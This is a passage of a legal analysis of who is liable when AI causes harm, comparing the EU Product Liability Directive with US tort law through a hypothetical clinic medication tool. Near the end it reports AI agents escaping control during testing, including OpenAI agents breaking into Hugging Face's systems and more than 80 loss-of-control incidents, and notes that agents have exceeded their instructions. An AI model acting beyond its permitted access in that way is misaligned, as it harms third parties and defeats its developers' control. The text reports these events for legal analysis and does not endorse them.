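The patient can therefore recover the cost of her treatment and her lost earnings. Whether she can also recover for pain and suffering depends on national law. Germany's draft allowed it under general civil law, according to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025), which the firm has since updated. If a health insurer has already paid for her treatment, it can take over that part of her claim.

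An injured person has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the firm responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If someone substantially modifies the product and supplies it again, the ten-year period restarts.

The directive does not cover the clinic's own losses, such as the cost of rechecking prescriptions. The clinic has to recover those under its contract with the fine-tuner or under national law. The directive also gives no claim to a patient who received discriminatory advice but suffered no injury, so she would need a claim under discrimination law or some other national rule.

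### Which firms are liable

The manufacturer is liable first. A firm is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product. The fine-tuner developed the medication tool and sells it under its own name, so it is the manufacturer. It is also liable for defects in any component it built into the tool.

The base model is probably such a component, since a component can be any item, tangible or intangible, that a firm integrates into a product or connects to it. The developer, as the model's maker, is also liable if a defect in the model made the tool defective and the fine-tuner integrated the model or agreed to its integration. The second condition is plainly met here.

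Proving that a base model was defective is harder. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and its interaction with other products. A general-purpose model with clear warnings might meet reasonable expectations even if it sometimes gets drug questions wrong. If the developer advertised the same model to hospitals, a court could expect more of it. When a product's purpose is to prevent harm, its failure to do so also counts towards a defect, which favours the patient in a claim over the finished tool.

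Many developers are outside the EU, and the patient would prefer not to sue abroad. If the maker of a product or component is foreign, she can also sue the importer and the maker's authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that acts for it under a written mandate. If there is neither, she can sue a fulfilment company that handled the goods, but software rarely involves one.

These rules matter when a foreign fine-tuner sells directly to the clinic over the internet. The clinic is probably not an importer, because it does not supply the tool to anyone else. The patient would then seek compensation from the authorised representative, which EU medical device law requires foreign manufacturers to appoint. If she cannot identify any liable firm in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month is liable itself.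 Some online marketplaces have the same duty.

### When a modifier counts as the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing hazard or increases the risk.

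Medical fine-tuning could easily meet this two-part test. It turns a general model into a dosing tool, and wrong doses are a new hazard unless the developer's risk assessment already considered them. The test does not depend on the amount of computing used, so a fine-tuner far below the AI Act's one-third threshold may still have substantially modified the model under product liability law.

The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, wanted the German act to state that installing, maintaining or repairing a product does not normally make a firm its manufacturer. It feared that injured consumers would otherwise seek compensation from the local contractor simply because it was nearby.

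Whether the developer stays liable could depend on the words "outside the manufacturer's control". A modification by someone else is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service, or a licence whose purpose is fine-tuning, has consented to its customers' changes in general. It could still argue that it never agreed to a medical version.

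The effect of a licence that does not mention fine-tuning is less clear. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to an add-on component merely by failing to prohibit it. If courts treat modifications the same way, silence will favour the developer, and expressly permitting fine-tuning will weaken its position. Developers therefore have a reason to leave the subject out of their licences, although a customer who pays for a model to train it further will want written permission.

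### The defences for component makers and modifiers

Article 11 lists the defences, and the firm that relies on one has to prove it. A component maker is not liable if the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. A firm that modifies a product is not liable if the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. For example, a firm that rebuilt a tool's alarm function could use this defence against a claim about the tool's dose calculator.

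If an expert compares the base model with the fine-tuned one and only the fine-tuned model recommends the wrong dose, the developer has a good argument that the defect comes from the design of the tool. If both models recommend the wrong dose, that defence probably fails, and the developer would have to argue that its base model was safe enough for a general-purpose product.

The fine-tuner is liable in both situations, because a manufacturer is responsible for its components. A firm that developed a new tool and put its name on it is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that it only modified the developer's model and that the defect is in a part it did not affect. Even if a court accepted that the firm was only a modifier, fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, and it is not obvious what would count as a "part" of a neural network.

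A firm can also defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence is much narrower for software than for products without it, because it fails if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, namely software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. If the fine-tuner agreed to receive the developer's updates and one makes the tool less accurate, the fine-tuner is liable to a patient injured as a result, and the developer may be liable too.

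The last important defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is objective, so even a small firm cannot plead ignorance of a defect that a known test would have revealed. Member states may remove this defence under certain conditions. Covington found that nine countries, including Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, had kept it in their laws or drafts, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The developer of a new kind of model could therefore be liable for an unpredictable failure in Finland but not in Denmark.

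### Whether the clinic is liable under the directive

The directive applies to "economic operators", which are manufacturers, providers of related digital services, authorised representatives, importers, fulfilment companies and distributors. A clinic that buys the tool and has its staff use it is none of these, because it uses the tool to treat the patient but does not supply it to her. Its position changes if it does more than buy and use the tool.

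| What the clinic does | Its position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Buys the tool for its staff | Not an economic operator |
| Builds its own tool and uses it on patients | Manufacturer |
| Puts its name on the fine-tuner's tool so that it appears to be the maker | Manufacturer |
| Substantially retrains the tool without the fine-tuner's consent, then uses it | Probably treated as the manufacturer |
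| Gives patients a copy to use at home | Distributor, liable only if it fails to name a liable firm or its supplier in time |

The Court of Justice distinguished similarly between using and producing a product under the 1985 directive. In a 2011 case, a heated mattress had burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at a hospital in Besançon, France. The Court held that the directive did not cover the hospital because it had only used the mattress, but that French law could make it pay without fault, provided that the hospital or the boy could still pursue the manufacturer. In a 2001 Danish case, a hospital had prepared its own fluid for flushing a donor kidney, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The hospital was the producer, and its public funding did not exempt it from liability.

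The new directive also leaves the patient's other rights under national law intact. She can sue the clinic for negligence or breach of its contract with her while also suing the fine-tuner for the defect. In most countries she would have to show that the clinic did something wrong, such as using the tool on children against the instructions.

### How the patient can prove the defect

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Since she cannot inspect the model, she will usually first ask the court to order disclosure under Article 9. To obtain it, she must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a printout of the advice and a guideline giving a much lower dose. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. A defendant can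 obtain evidence from her in a similar way.

The disclosure order covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the patient sues only the fine-tuner, she may never see the developer's test results, so she has a reason to sue both firms. The clinic may have the log of what the nurse typed. If the clinic is not a defendant to the product claim, the patient has to get the log under ordinary national procedure.

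Countries also differ on whether a defendant must compile existing information into a new document. Covington reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order this, while Finland's does not require anyone to create new material. Raw test logs could be of little use to a Finnish patient, although the directive lets courts require evidence to be presented in an easily understandable way.

Article 10 then provides five presumptions, each of which the defendant can rebut.

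| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | How the defendant could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence after an order | The product was defective | Prove that the tool was safe, by other evidence or late disclosure |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | Prove that the tool was safe despite the breach |
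| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The product was defective | Prove that something else explains the failure |
| The product was defective and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | Prove another cause, such as an earlier illness |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Prove that the tool was safe or did not cause the injury |

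Under the directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it does not meet a safety requirement meant to protect against the harm the claimant suffered. These requirements will come mainly from medical device law at first, and later possibly from the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well. A fine-tuner's failure to carry out a required clinical evaluation would probably trigger the presumption, but a mistake in its postal address on the label would not.

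The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A tool that recommends 50 times the maximum dose to an adult with a complete record has failed about as clearly. A dose 20 percent too high for someone with weak kidneys may be just as harmful, but a court would need an expert to tell it that the dose was wrong.

The presumption for excessive difficulty is designed for that sort of case. According to the preamble, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system's particular characteristics make causation hard to establish, but she still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. That is a considerably lower standard than usual in a country whose judges normally need to be convinced of a fact. The defendant can also dispute that her difficulties are excessive, perhaps by pointing to the test records it has already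 disclosed.

The wording of this last presumption may vary by country. Reed Smith found less demanding language than "excessive difficulties" in the Finnish and Swedish proposals. The directive generally forbids national laws stricter or more lenient than its text, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether those versions are lawful.

None of the presumptions applies just because a firm failed to run tests. If the fine-tuner has no results to disclose, the patient has to show that it broke a legal duty to test, or use other evidence to show that a defect is likely.

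### What the contracts can and cannot change

Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can exclude or limit a firm's liability to the injured person. If the clinic's admission form waives claims against software makers, the patient still keeps their rights under the directive.

Under Article 13, the firms liable for the defective tool owe the patient the full amount even if the clinic was also careless. They may owe less if she was at fault herself, for instance by taking twice the prescribed dose, or if someone she is responsible for was at fault. She is not responsible for the nurse, so the nurse's carelessness does not reduce the amount.

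When more than one firm is liable under the directive, they are jointly and severally liable, and a firm that has paid may seek recourse from the others under national law. Contracts between the firms can affect this recourse, and if they are silent, the national default applies. Germany's product liability act of 1989, which the new act replaces, divided the loss mainly according to how far each party had caused it, unless another rule applied.

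Assume the tool and the base model are both defective and the clinic was negligent. A court attributes 50 percent of the loss to the fine-tuner, 30 percent to the clinic and 20 percent to the developer. The patient sues the developer, which has the most money, and receives 1,000,000. The developer can recover 500,000 from the fine-tuner. It can recover the clinic's 300,000 only if national law allows recourse between firms that are liable on different grounds, because the directive provides for recourse only against other economic operators. Otherwise, the developer and the fine-tuner have to bear the clinic's share.

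If the base model is not defective, the fine-tuner is the only firm liable under the directive, and it may be too small to pay. Member states may then compensate victims from a fund, but the directive does not require them to set one up.

The directive has one special rule about recourse, for small software suppliers. A manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product loses its recourse against that firm if the contract waives recourse and the firm was a small enterprise when it released the software. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, counting related companies. If the contract is silent, the manufacturer keeps its recourse, so a small supplier that wants protection has to ask for a waiver.

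This rule does not help the fine-tuner in the clinic case, because the fine-tuner is the firm that integrated the software, and the developer is presumably too large to benefit. If a big record-keeping company built the fine-tuner's tool into its own product, however, it could try to pass the patient's 1,000,000 on to the fine-tuner under a silent contract, but not under one with a waiver. The patient could sue the fine-tuner directly in either case, because the waiver affects only the two firms.

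The rule may add little, since two companies can usually waive recourse under ordinary contract law. Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts left it out, and that the German government considered it unnecessary for this reason. The rule also does not forbid large developers from negotiating similar waivers or an indemnity like OpenAI's, though the validity of those terms depends on national contract law.

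### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault, such as the patient's negligence claim against the clinic. It would have left national negligence law in place but made causation easier to prove. A court would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused an AI system's output if the claimant established that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage.

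The defendant could rebut the presumption. For high-risk systems, the defendant could also prevent the presumption from applying by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused.

Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal covered harm to companies and other organisations, as Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports. But it might not have helped the patient in the clinic case, where a nurse read the AI system's advice and acted on it. The proposal's preamble excluded harm that follows from a person's decision when the AI system only gave advice.

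The proposal had opponents in the European Parliament from the start. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting one committee's opinion, rejected it as harmful to business and wanted to see the effects of the Product Liability Directive first. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced it intended to drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

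Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that the European Parliament was divided over the Commission's decision to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member responsible for the proposal, warned of a "Wild West", while his own group supported the withdrawal in another committee. Consumer and civil society organisations asked the Commission to draft new rules immediately. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, replied that the EU should fully implement the AI Act first, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, and in December the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

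The dispute returned a year later, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying everyone would hold the manufacturer liable for the charger (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She wants an act that also covers the development and testing of AI. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei had argued shortly before that fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

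Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela explained that the Commission had supported the directive but had met great reluctance from national governments. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some of the same issues.

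Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because makers of AI software will face much the same liability as charger makers once their countries adopt the new directive. Her point about testing is stronger. A developer whose agent escapes from an internal test may be able to avoid liability entirely by proving that it had not yet placed the agent on the market or put it into service. Hugging Face, the AI company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, could not claim under the directive, since it is not a natural person. Kokalari does not address either problem in reply.

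Reviving the old proposal would help companies more than patients whose doctors followed an AI system's advice. Without it, claims based on fault generally fall under each country's own tort law (Baker McKenzie, 2026), so the patient's claim against the clinic could succeed in one member state and fail in another on the same facts.

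## How courts assign responsibility where no AI statute does

The United States has no federal law like the Product Liability Directive. If the clinic is in an American state, the patient's $1,000,000 claim rests mainly on common law, which judges develop case by case and which varies between states.

Courts have long held that a manufacturer can owe reasonable care to people it has no contract with. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wooden wheel collapsed and threw the driver from his car. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and sold the car to a dealer, so it had no contract with the driver. New York's highest court held Buick liable anyway, because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. Like Buick, the fine-tuner built another firm's component into its own product, and it owes the patient reasonable care even though she never dealt with it.

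### What the patient can claim from each firm

Negligence law applies to all three firms. The developer might have ignored reports that its model confuses drug names, or the fine-tuner might have sold the tool without evaluating it. The clinic might have let staff follow the tool's advice unchecked, and as an employer it is also liable for the nurse's mistakes. None of these claims depends on whether the tool is a product.

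American courts generally apply strict product liability only to firms that sell or distribute products, and they treat a clinic that uses a product on a patient as providing a service. The patient can therefore bring a strict liability claim only against the fine-tuner and the developer.

Both firms could argue that bad advice is not a product, citing *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In that case, two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick and eat wild ones. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and a dosing tool is closer to those charts than to the book. The court also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

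*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known American ruling on who is responsible for harm involving AI when no AI statute assigns responsibility. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots that imitated fictional characters on the Character.AI app. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

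The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume her allegations were true. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats. A Florida trial court had made the same distinction in 2022 for Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone.

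The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this line illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The clinic case partly supports his view, since a wrong dose is both a piece of information and a software failure. The patient would do better to point to a design choice, such as the lack of any check of the tool's answers against a table of maximum doses.

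To establish a design defect, many states also require her to prove that a safer alternative, like that table, existed. In California, however, once she shows that the design caused her injury, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) requires the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This puts the burden on the firm that has the test records, much as the presumptions in the EU directive would.

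She could also claim that the fine-tuner failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. This claim often fails on causation. Under the Florida law applied in *Garcia*, a user who never read the existing warning cannot blame the injury on its wording. Garcia only had to allege that a proper warning would have led her to keep her son off the app, not show that she habitually heeded warnings. If the nurse clicked past every warning, the fine-tuner will argue that a better one would have changed nothing.

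One defence is specific to medicine. If the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the tool through its full premarket process, federal law would bar most state claims against the manufacturer under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Most medical AI reaches the market by quicker routes, which leave state claims largely intact.

### When a supplier is liable for its component

The patient can more easily sue the fine-tuner, but the developer has more money. Whether product liability extends to the developer depends on the rule for component suppliers, which the American Law Institute set out in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that summarizes the common law in its Restatements, which courts often adopt.

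Under section 5, a supplier is liable if its component is defective in itself and the defect causes the harm. A supplier of a sound component is liable only if it takes a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Otherwise the firm that chose the component is responsible, since a maker of general-purpose parts cannot be expected to study every product its customers design.

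A base model is a general-purpose part in this sense, so it isn't defective just because it doesn't suit one use. The patient would have to show that it was unreasonably dangerous as the developer sold it. A model that outputs false drug interactions might meet that test if the developer could have reduced the problem at modest cost. Comparing the base model's answers with the fine-tuned model's, as Hacker and Holweg recommend, would again provide much of the evidence. The table applies if the finished tool is a defective product.

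| What the evidence shows | Developer | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|
| The base model gives the same wrong dose, and a safer design was feasible | Liable for a component that is defective in itself | Liable as seller of the tool |
| The base model gives the same wrong dose, but is reasonably safe as a general-purpose model | Probably not liable | Liable as seller of the tool |
| Only the fine-tuned model gives the wrong dose, and the developer supplied nothing but the model | Not liable under section 5 | Liable as seller of the tool |
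| Only the fine-tuned model gives the wrong dose, and the developer's engineers helped design the medical version | Probably liable for its part in the integration | Liable as seller of the tool |

The rule in the last row gives developers a reason not to help customers with safety, because an engineer who helps make a customer's medical tool safer also makes the developer more likely to be liable. The Restatement's commentary reduces this problem by providing that technical services or advice about a component do not by themselves count as substantial participation.

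*Garcia* tested the rule on a large language model. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google declined to release to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start their own company. The plaintiff, Garcia, alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underlying the Character.AI app, contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and later provided cloud computing that the app could not exist without. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that the app contained none of its proprietary parts.

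The judge agreed with Google that it would not have supplied a component if the startup had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia had alleged more, and the judge found that Google's "considerable level of involvement" supported the theory that it had substantially participated in the integration.

Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any firm that offers a model for use in other companies' products strictly liable for any harm those products cause. Developers might then stop letting third parties build on their models, which would concentrate the industry further. The order requires both an actual component and real involvement in the integration, so it does not go that far. His concern is better founded for models that are themselves defective, because section 5 then makes the supplier liable even if it had no involvement in the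 integration.

The ruling is weakest where it relies on cloud services. The judge cited an earlier case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court found no substantial participation. It is hard to see why renting out processors should count as more participation than jointly designing a seat. If other courts follow *Garcia* on this point, and the host in the clinic case tailored its service to the tool, the host could also become a defendant despite having done nothing wrong.

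Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The judge let this claim proceed too, because Google employees had allegedly researched the dangers of its models and Google had fitted its services to the startup's needs. A developer in the clinic case would face a similar claim if it knew that the medication tool was defective and kept helping the fine-tuner run it, but ordinary licensing would not be enough.

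The parties in Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will decide whether these theories hold on its facts unless the case reopens. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* lists Google among the settling defendants. The settlement is not evidence that the component theory would have succeeded, since companies settle for many reasons.

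The app's maker filed for bankruptcy in October with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive partly blamed legal difficulties, CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Claimants therefore have a reason to look for a second defendant further up the supply chain.

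### When changes or warnings downstream protect the developer

Even if the base model was defective, the developer can argue that the fine-tuner changed it too much for the developer to be liable. American courts have long recognised such a defence. In New York's leading case, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine because the gate interfered with production. A 17-year-old worker put his hand through the hole and was badly hurt. The machine's manufacturer had reason to know that the gate did not suit this customer, but the court held that the company was not liable for a safe design that somebody else had made dangerous.

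In New York, a manufacturer can still be liable after an owner removes a safety feature if the manufacturer designed that feature to be removable. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the state's highest court let a claim proceed over a forklift whose overhead guard the owner could take off. A developer's setting that turns off a content filter is more like that guard than a safeguard meant to be permanent. A fine-tuner that trains a model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests has disabled a safeguard that was not designed to be removed.

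Courts in many other states, including California, ask whether the supplier could have foreseen the change. A developer that licenses a model for fine-tuning expects customers to alter its weights, so fine-tuning alone is a poor defence there. The developer would need to show that the specific change was unforeseeable, perhaps because the fine-tuner used corrupted data or ignored a ban on medical use. It could also argue on causation alone. If the original model answers the nurse's question correctly, the alteration explains the injury, and nobody needs to decide whether the alteration was substantial.

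The defence is weaker against a claim for failure to warn. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket removed the guard from a meat grinder, which later injured a teenage employee. New York's highest court ruled that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of such a change even when it is not liable for the design. A developer that knows fine-tuning can weaken its model's safeguards should therefore warn its customers, which takes little effort.

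A developer that has warned the fine-tuner will argue that it didn't also have to warn the clinic or the patient. California's Supreme Court defined this argument, called the sophisticated-intermediary defence, in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about a supplier of raw asbestos. The supplier must prove that it either gave its buyer adequate warnings or sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on.

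A developer does not automatically satisfy that test by selling to an AI company. The fine-tuner knows that language models make mistakes, but may not know that this model confuses two particular drugs, a flaw the developer discovered in its own testing. Anthropic's terms, which require customers to warn their users to check factual statements, would help to show reliance. The licence in the clinic case might contain no such requirement.

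The fine-tuner can make a related argument, based on the rule for prescription drugs and medical devices. Their makers can usually fulfil their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. If the fine-tuner told the clinic plainly that the tool was unreliable for children, it may have done enough, and a clinic that used it on children anyway would have difficulty defending itself. Both arguments apply only to claims about warnings, so a firm whose product has a design defect cannot avoid liability by describing the defect to its customer.

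### A vendor as its customer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a different kind of harm, discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* notes that Mobley sued only Workday, the vendor, and none of the employers.

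The federal employment statutes cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, in Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and, according to the legal research site Midpage, rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But she let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to its software the job of recommending some candidates and rejecting others. That reasoning would not cover software that merely applied an employer's own criteria.

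The difficulty with the theory is that an agent normally acts under its principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that a right to control is enough even if the employer rarely uses it, and that employers keep such a right because they can switch off features, override a rejection or end the contract. But nearly every customer can end a contract, so this reasoning could make almost any vendor an agent. The main difference between Workday and a database company is Workday's influence on the decision, and Chang would draw the boundary there.

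In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claims against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action, after the company disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications. On 22 June 2026 she ruled on claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday argued its liability must depend on that of its customers. She held instead that a vendor is directly liable under that law for its own part in the regulated activity. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

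*Mobley* would not help the injured patient much, because the court was interpreting statutes that name agents, and she can sue the fine-tuner for its own negligence without an agency theory. The case is more useful for showing that a court may hold a vendor responsible for a decision its customer formally made. A fine-tuner would find it harder to argue that it was merely a supplier if its tool sent prescriptions to a pharmacy without review than if the tool only displayed a suggestion.

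A ruling on evidence in the same case could matter more to the patient. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had selected it and the purpose of the tests was legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing for this reason. If developers did the same with medical tests, the patient might never see the results. Under the ruling, she could still argue that privilege doesn't cover tests a company uses to improve its product, because those tests serve a business purpose.

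### Blaming the AI system itself

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal held that a company must take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot is accurate, as it must with the rest of its website, and that customers need not check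 one page against another.

The decision is final but binds no other court, and it concerned a small sum of money rather than an injury. Whoever supplied the chatbot was not a party, so the tribunal did not consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier. The decision does support a default rule that a deployer is responsible to its own customers for what its system tells them. The clinic could expect similar treatment if it put the medication tool on its website for patients.

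California has written the tribunal's main point into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm. Those three verbs cover the developer, the fine-tuner and the clinic.

The act leaves other defences available. A defendant can still show that it took reasonable care, dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. In the clinic case, the developer could blame the fine-tuner's data, and the fine-tuner could show that the nurse entered the wrong weight. The act stops all three firms from blaming the tool, but does not help a court decide which of them is liable.

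The act may be hard to apply when foreseeability is disputed, especially in cases involving agents. A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted on its own but apparently can argue that nobody could have predicted what it did, although the same evidence could support both arguments. Blycha and colleagues respond that courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Agents have publicly exceeded their instructions before, so a firm that deploys one can foresee that it might do the same. That argument would defeat many claims that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, though it is harder to use against a developer that supplied only the base model and did not know that anyone would turn it into an agent.

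### Suits against developers for their own conduct

In the largest pending case of this kind, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI was testing its own models at the time, so it was both developer and user, and the case involves no fine-tuner or outside deployer.

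*People of California v. OpenAI Foundation* relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which bars interference with rights that a community shares. Neither depends on whether a model is a product. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards and misled the public, in part by disclosing only 27 of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

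If Bonta wins, California courts will have recognised duties that fall on a developer before it supplies a model, and that no licence could pass to a fine-tuner. But the suit mainly aims to change OpenAI's conduct. It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution and penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, penalties would total 400,000 dollars, less than one patient's loss in the clinic case. Counting each misled customer as a violation could produce a far larger figure.

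Other suits also involve developers that deal directly with the public. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists several private claims from 2025, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, over the suicide of a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. These cases may establish what counts as a defective chatbot or a careless developer, but they are unlikely to settle how courts divide responsibility when one firm trains a model, another changes it and a third relies on the model's advice.

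The American Law Institute is trying to fill that gap before the courts do. In October 2024 it approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, with Mark Geistfeld of New York University as its reporter (lead drafter). It chose to write principles, which recommend what the law should be, because there were too few decisions to summarise in a Restatement. Its projects normally take several years and many drafts. A text becomes the Institute's official position only when both its council and its members approve it, and even then it would not bind a judge in the clinic case.

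## American bills that would write a default rule

Several bills in Congress and the state legislatures name the firm that is liable first and set out when the loss moves to someone else. If enacted, they would bind a judge deciding a case where the contract is silent.

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when Durbin also retires. Its wording may last longer, since bills in Illinois and Maryland contain many of the same clauses. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, parts of the federal bill come from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group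 that drafts bills for state legislators.

### Who pays first under the AI LEAD Act

The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue over them in federal court. Its definition covers almost any software that makes or supports predictions, recommendations or decisions. The clinic's tool qualifies, and the base model very likely does too. Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill* (2025) confirms that the bill reaches AI in health care settings.

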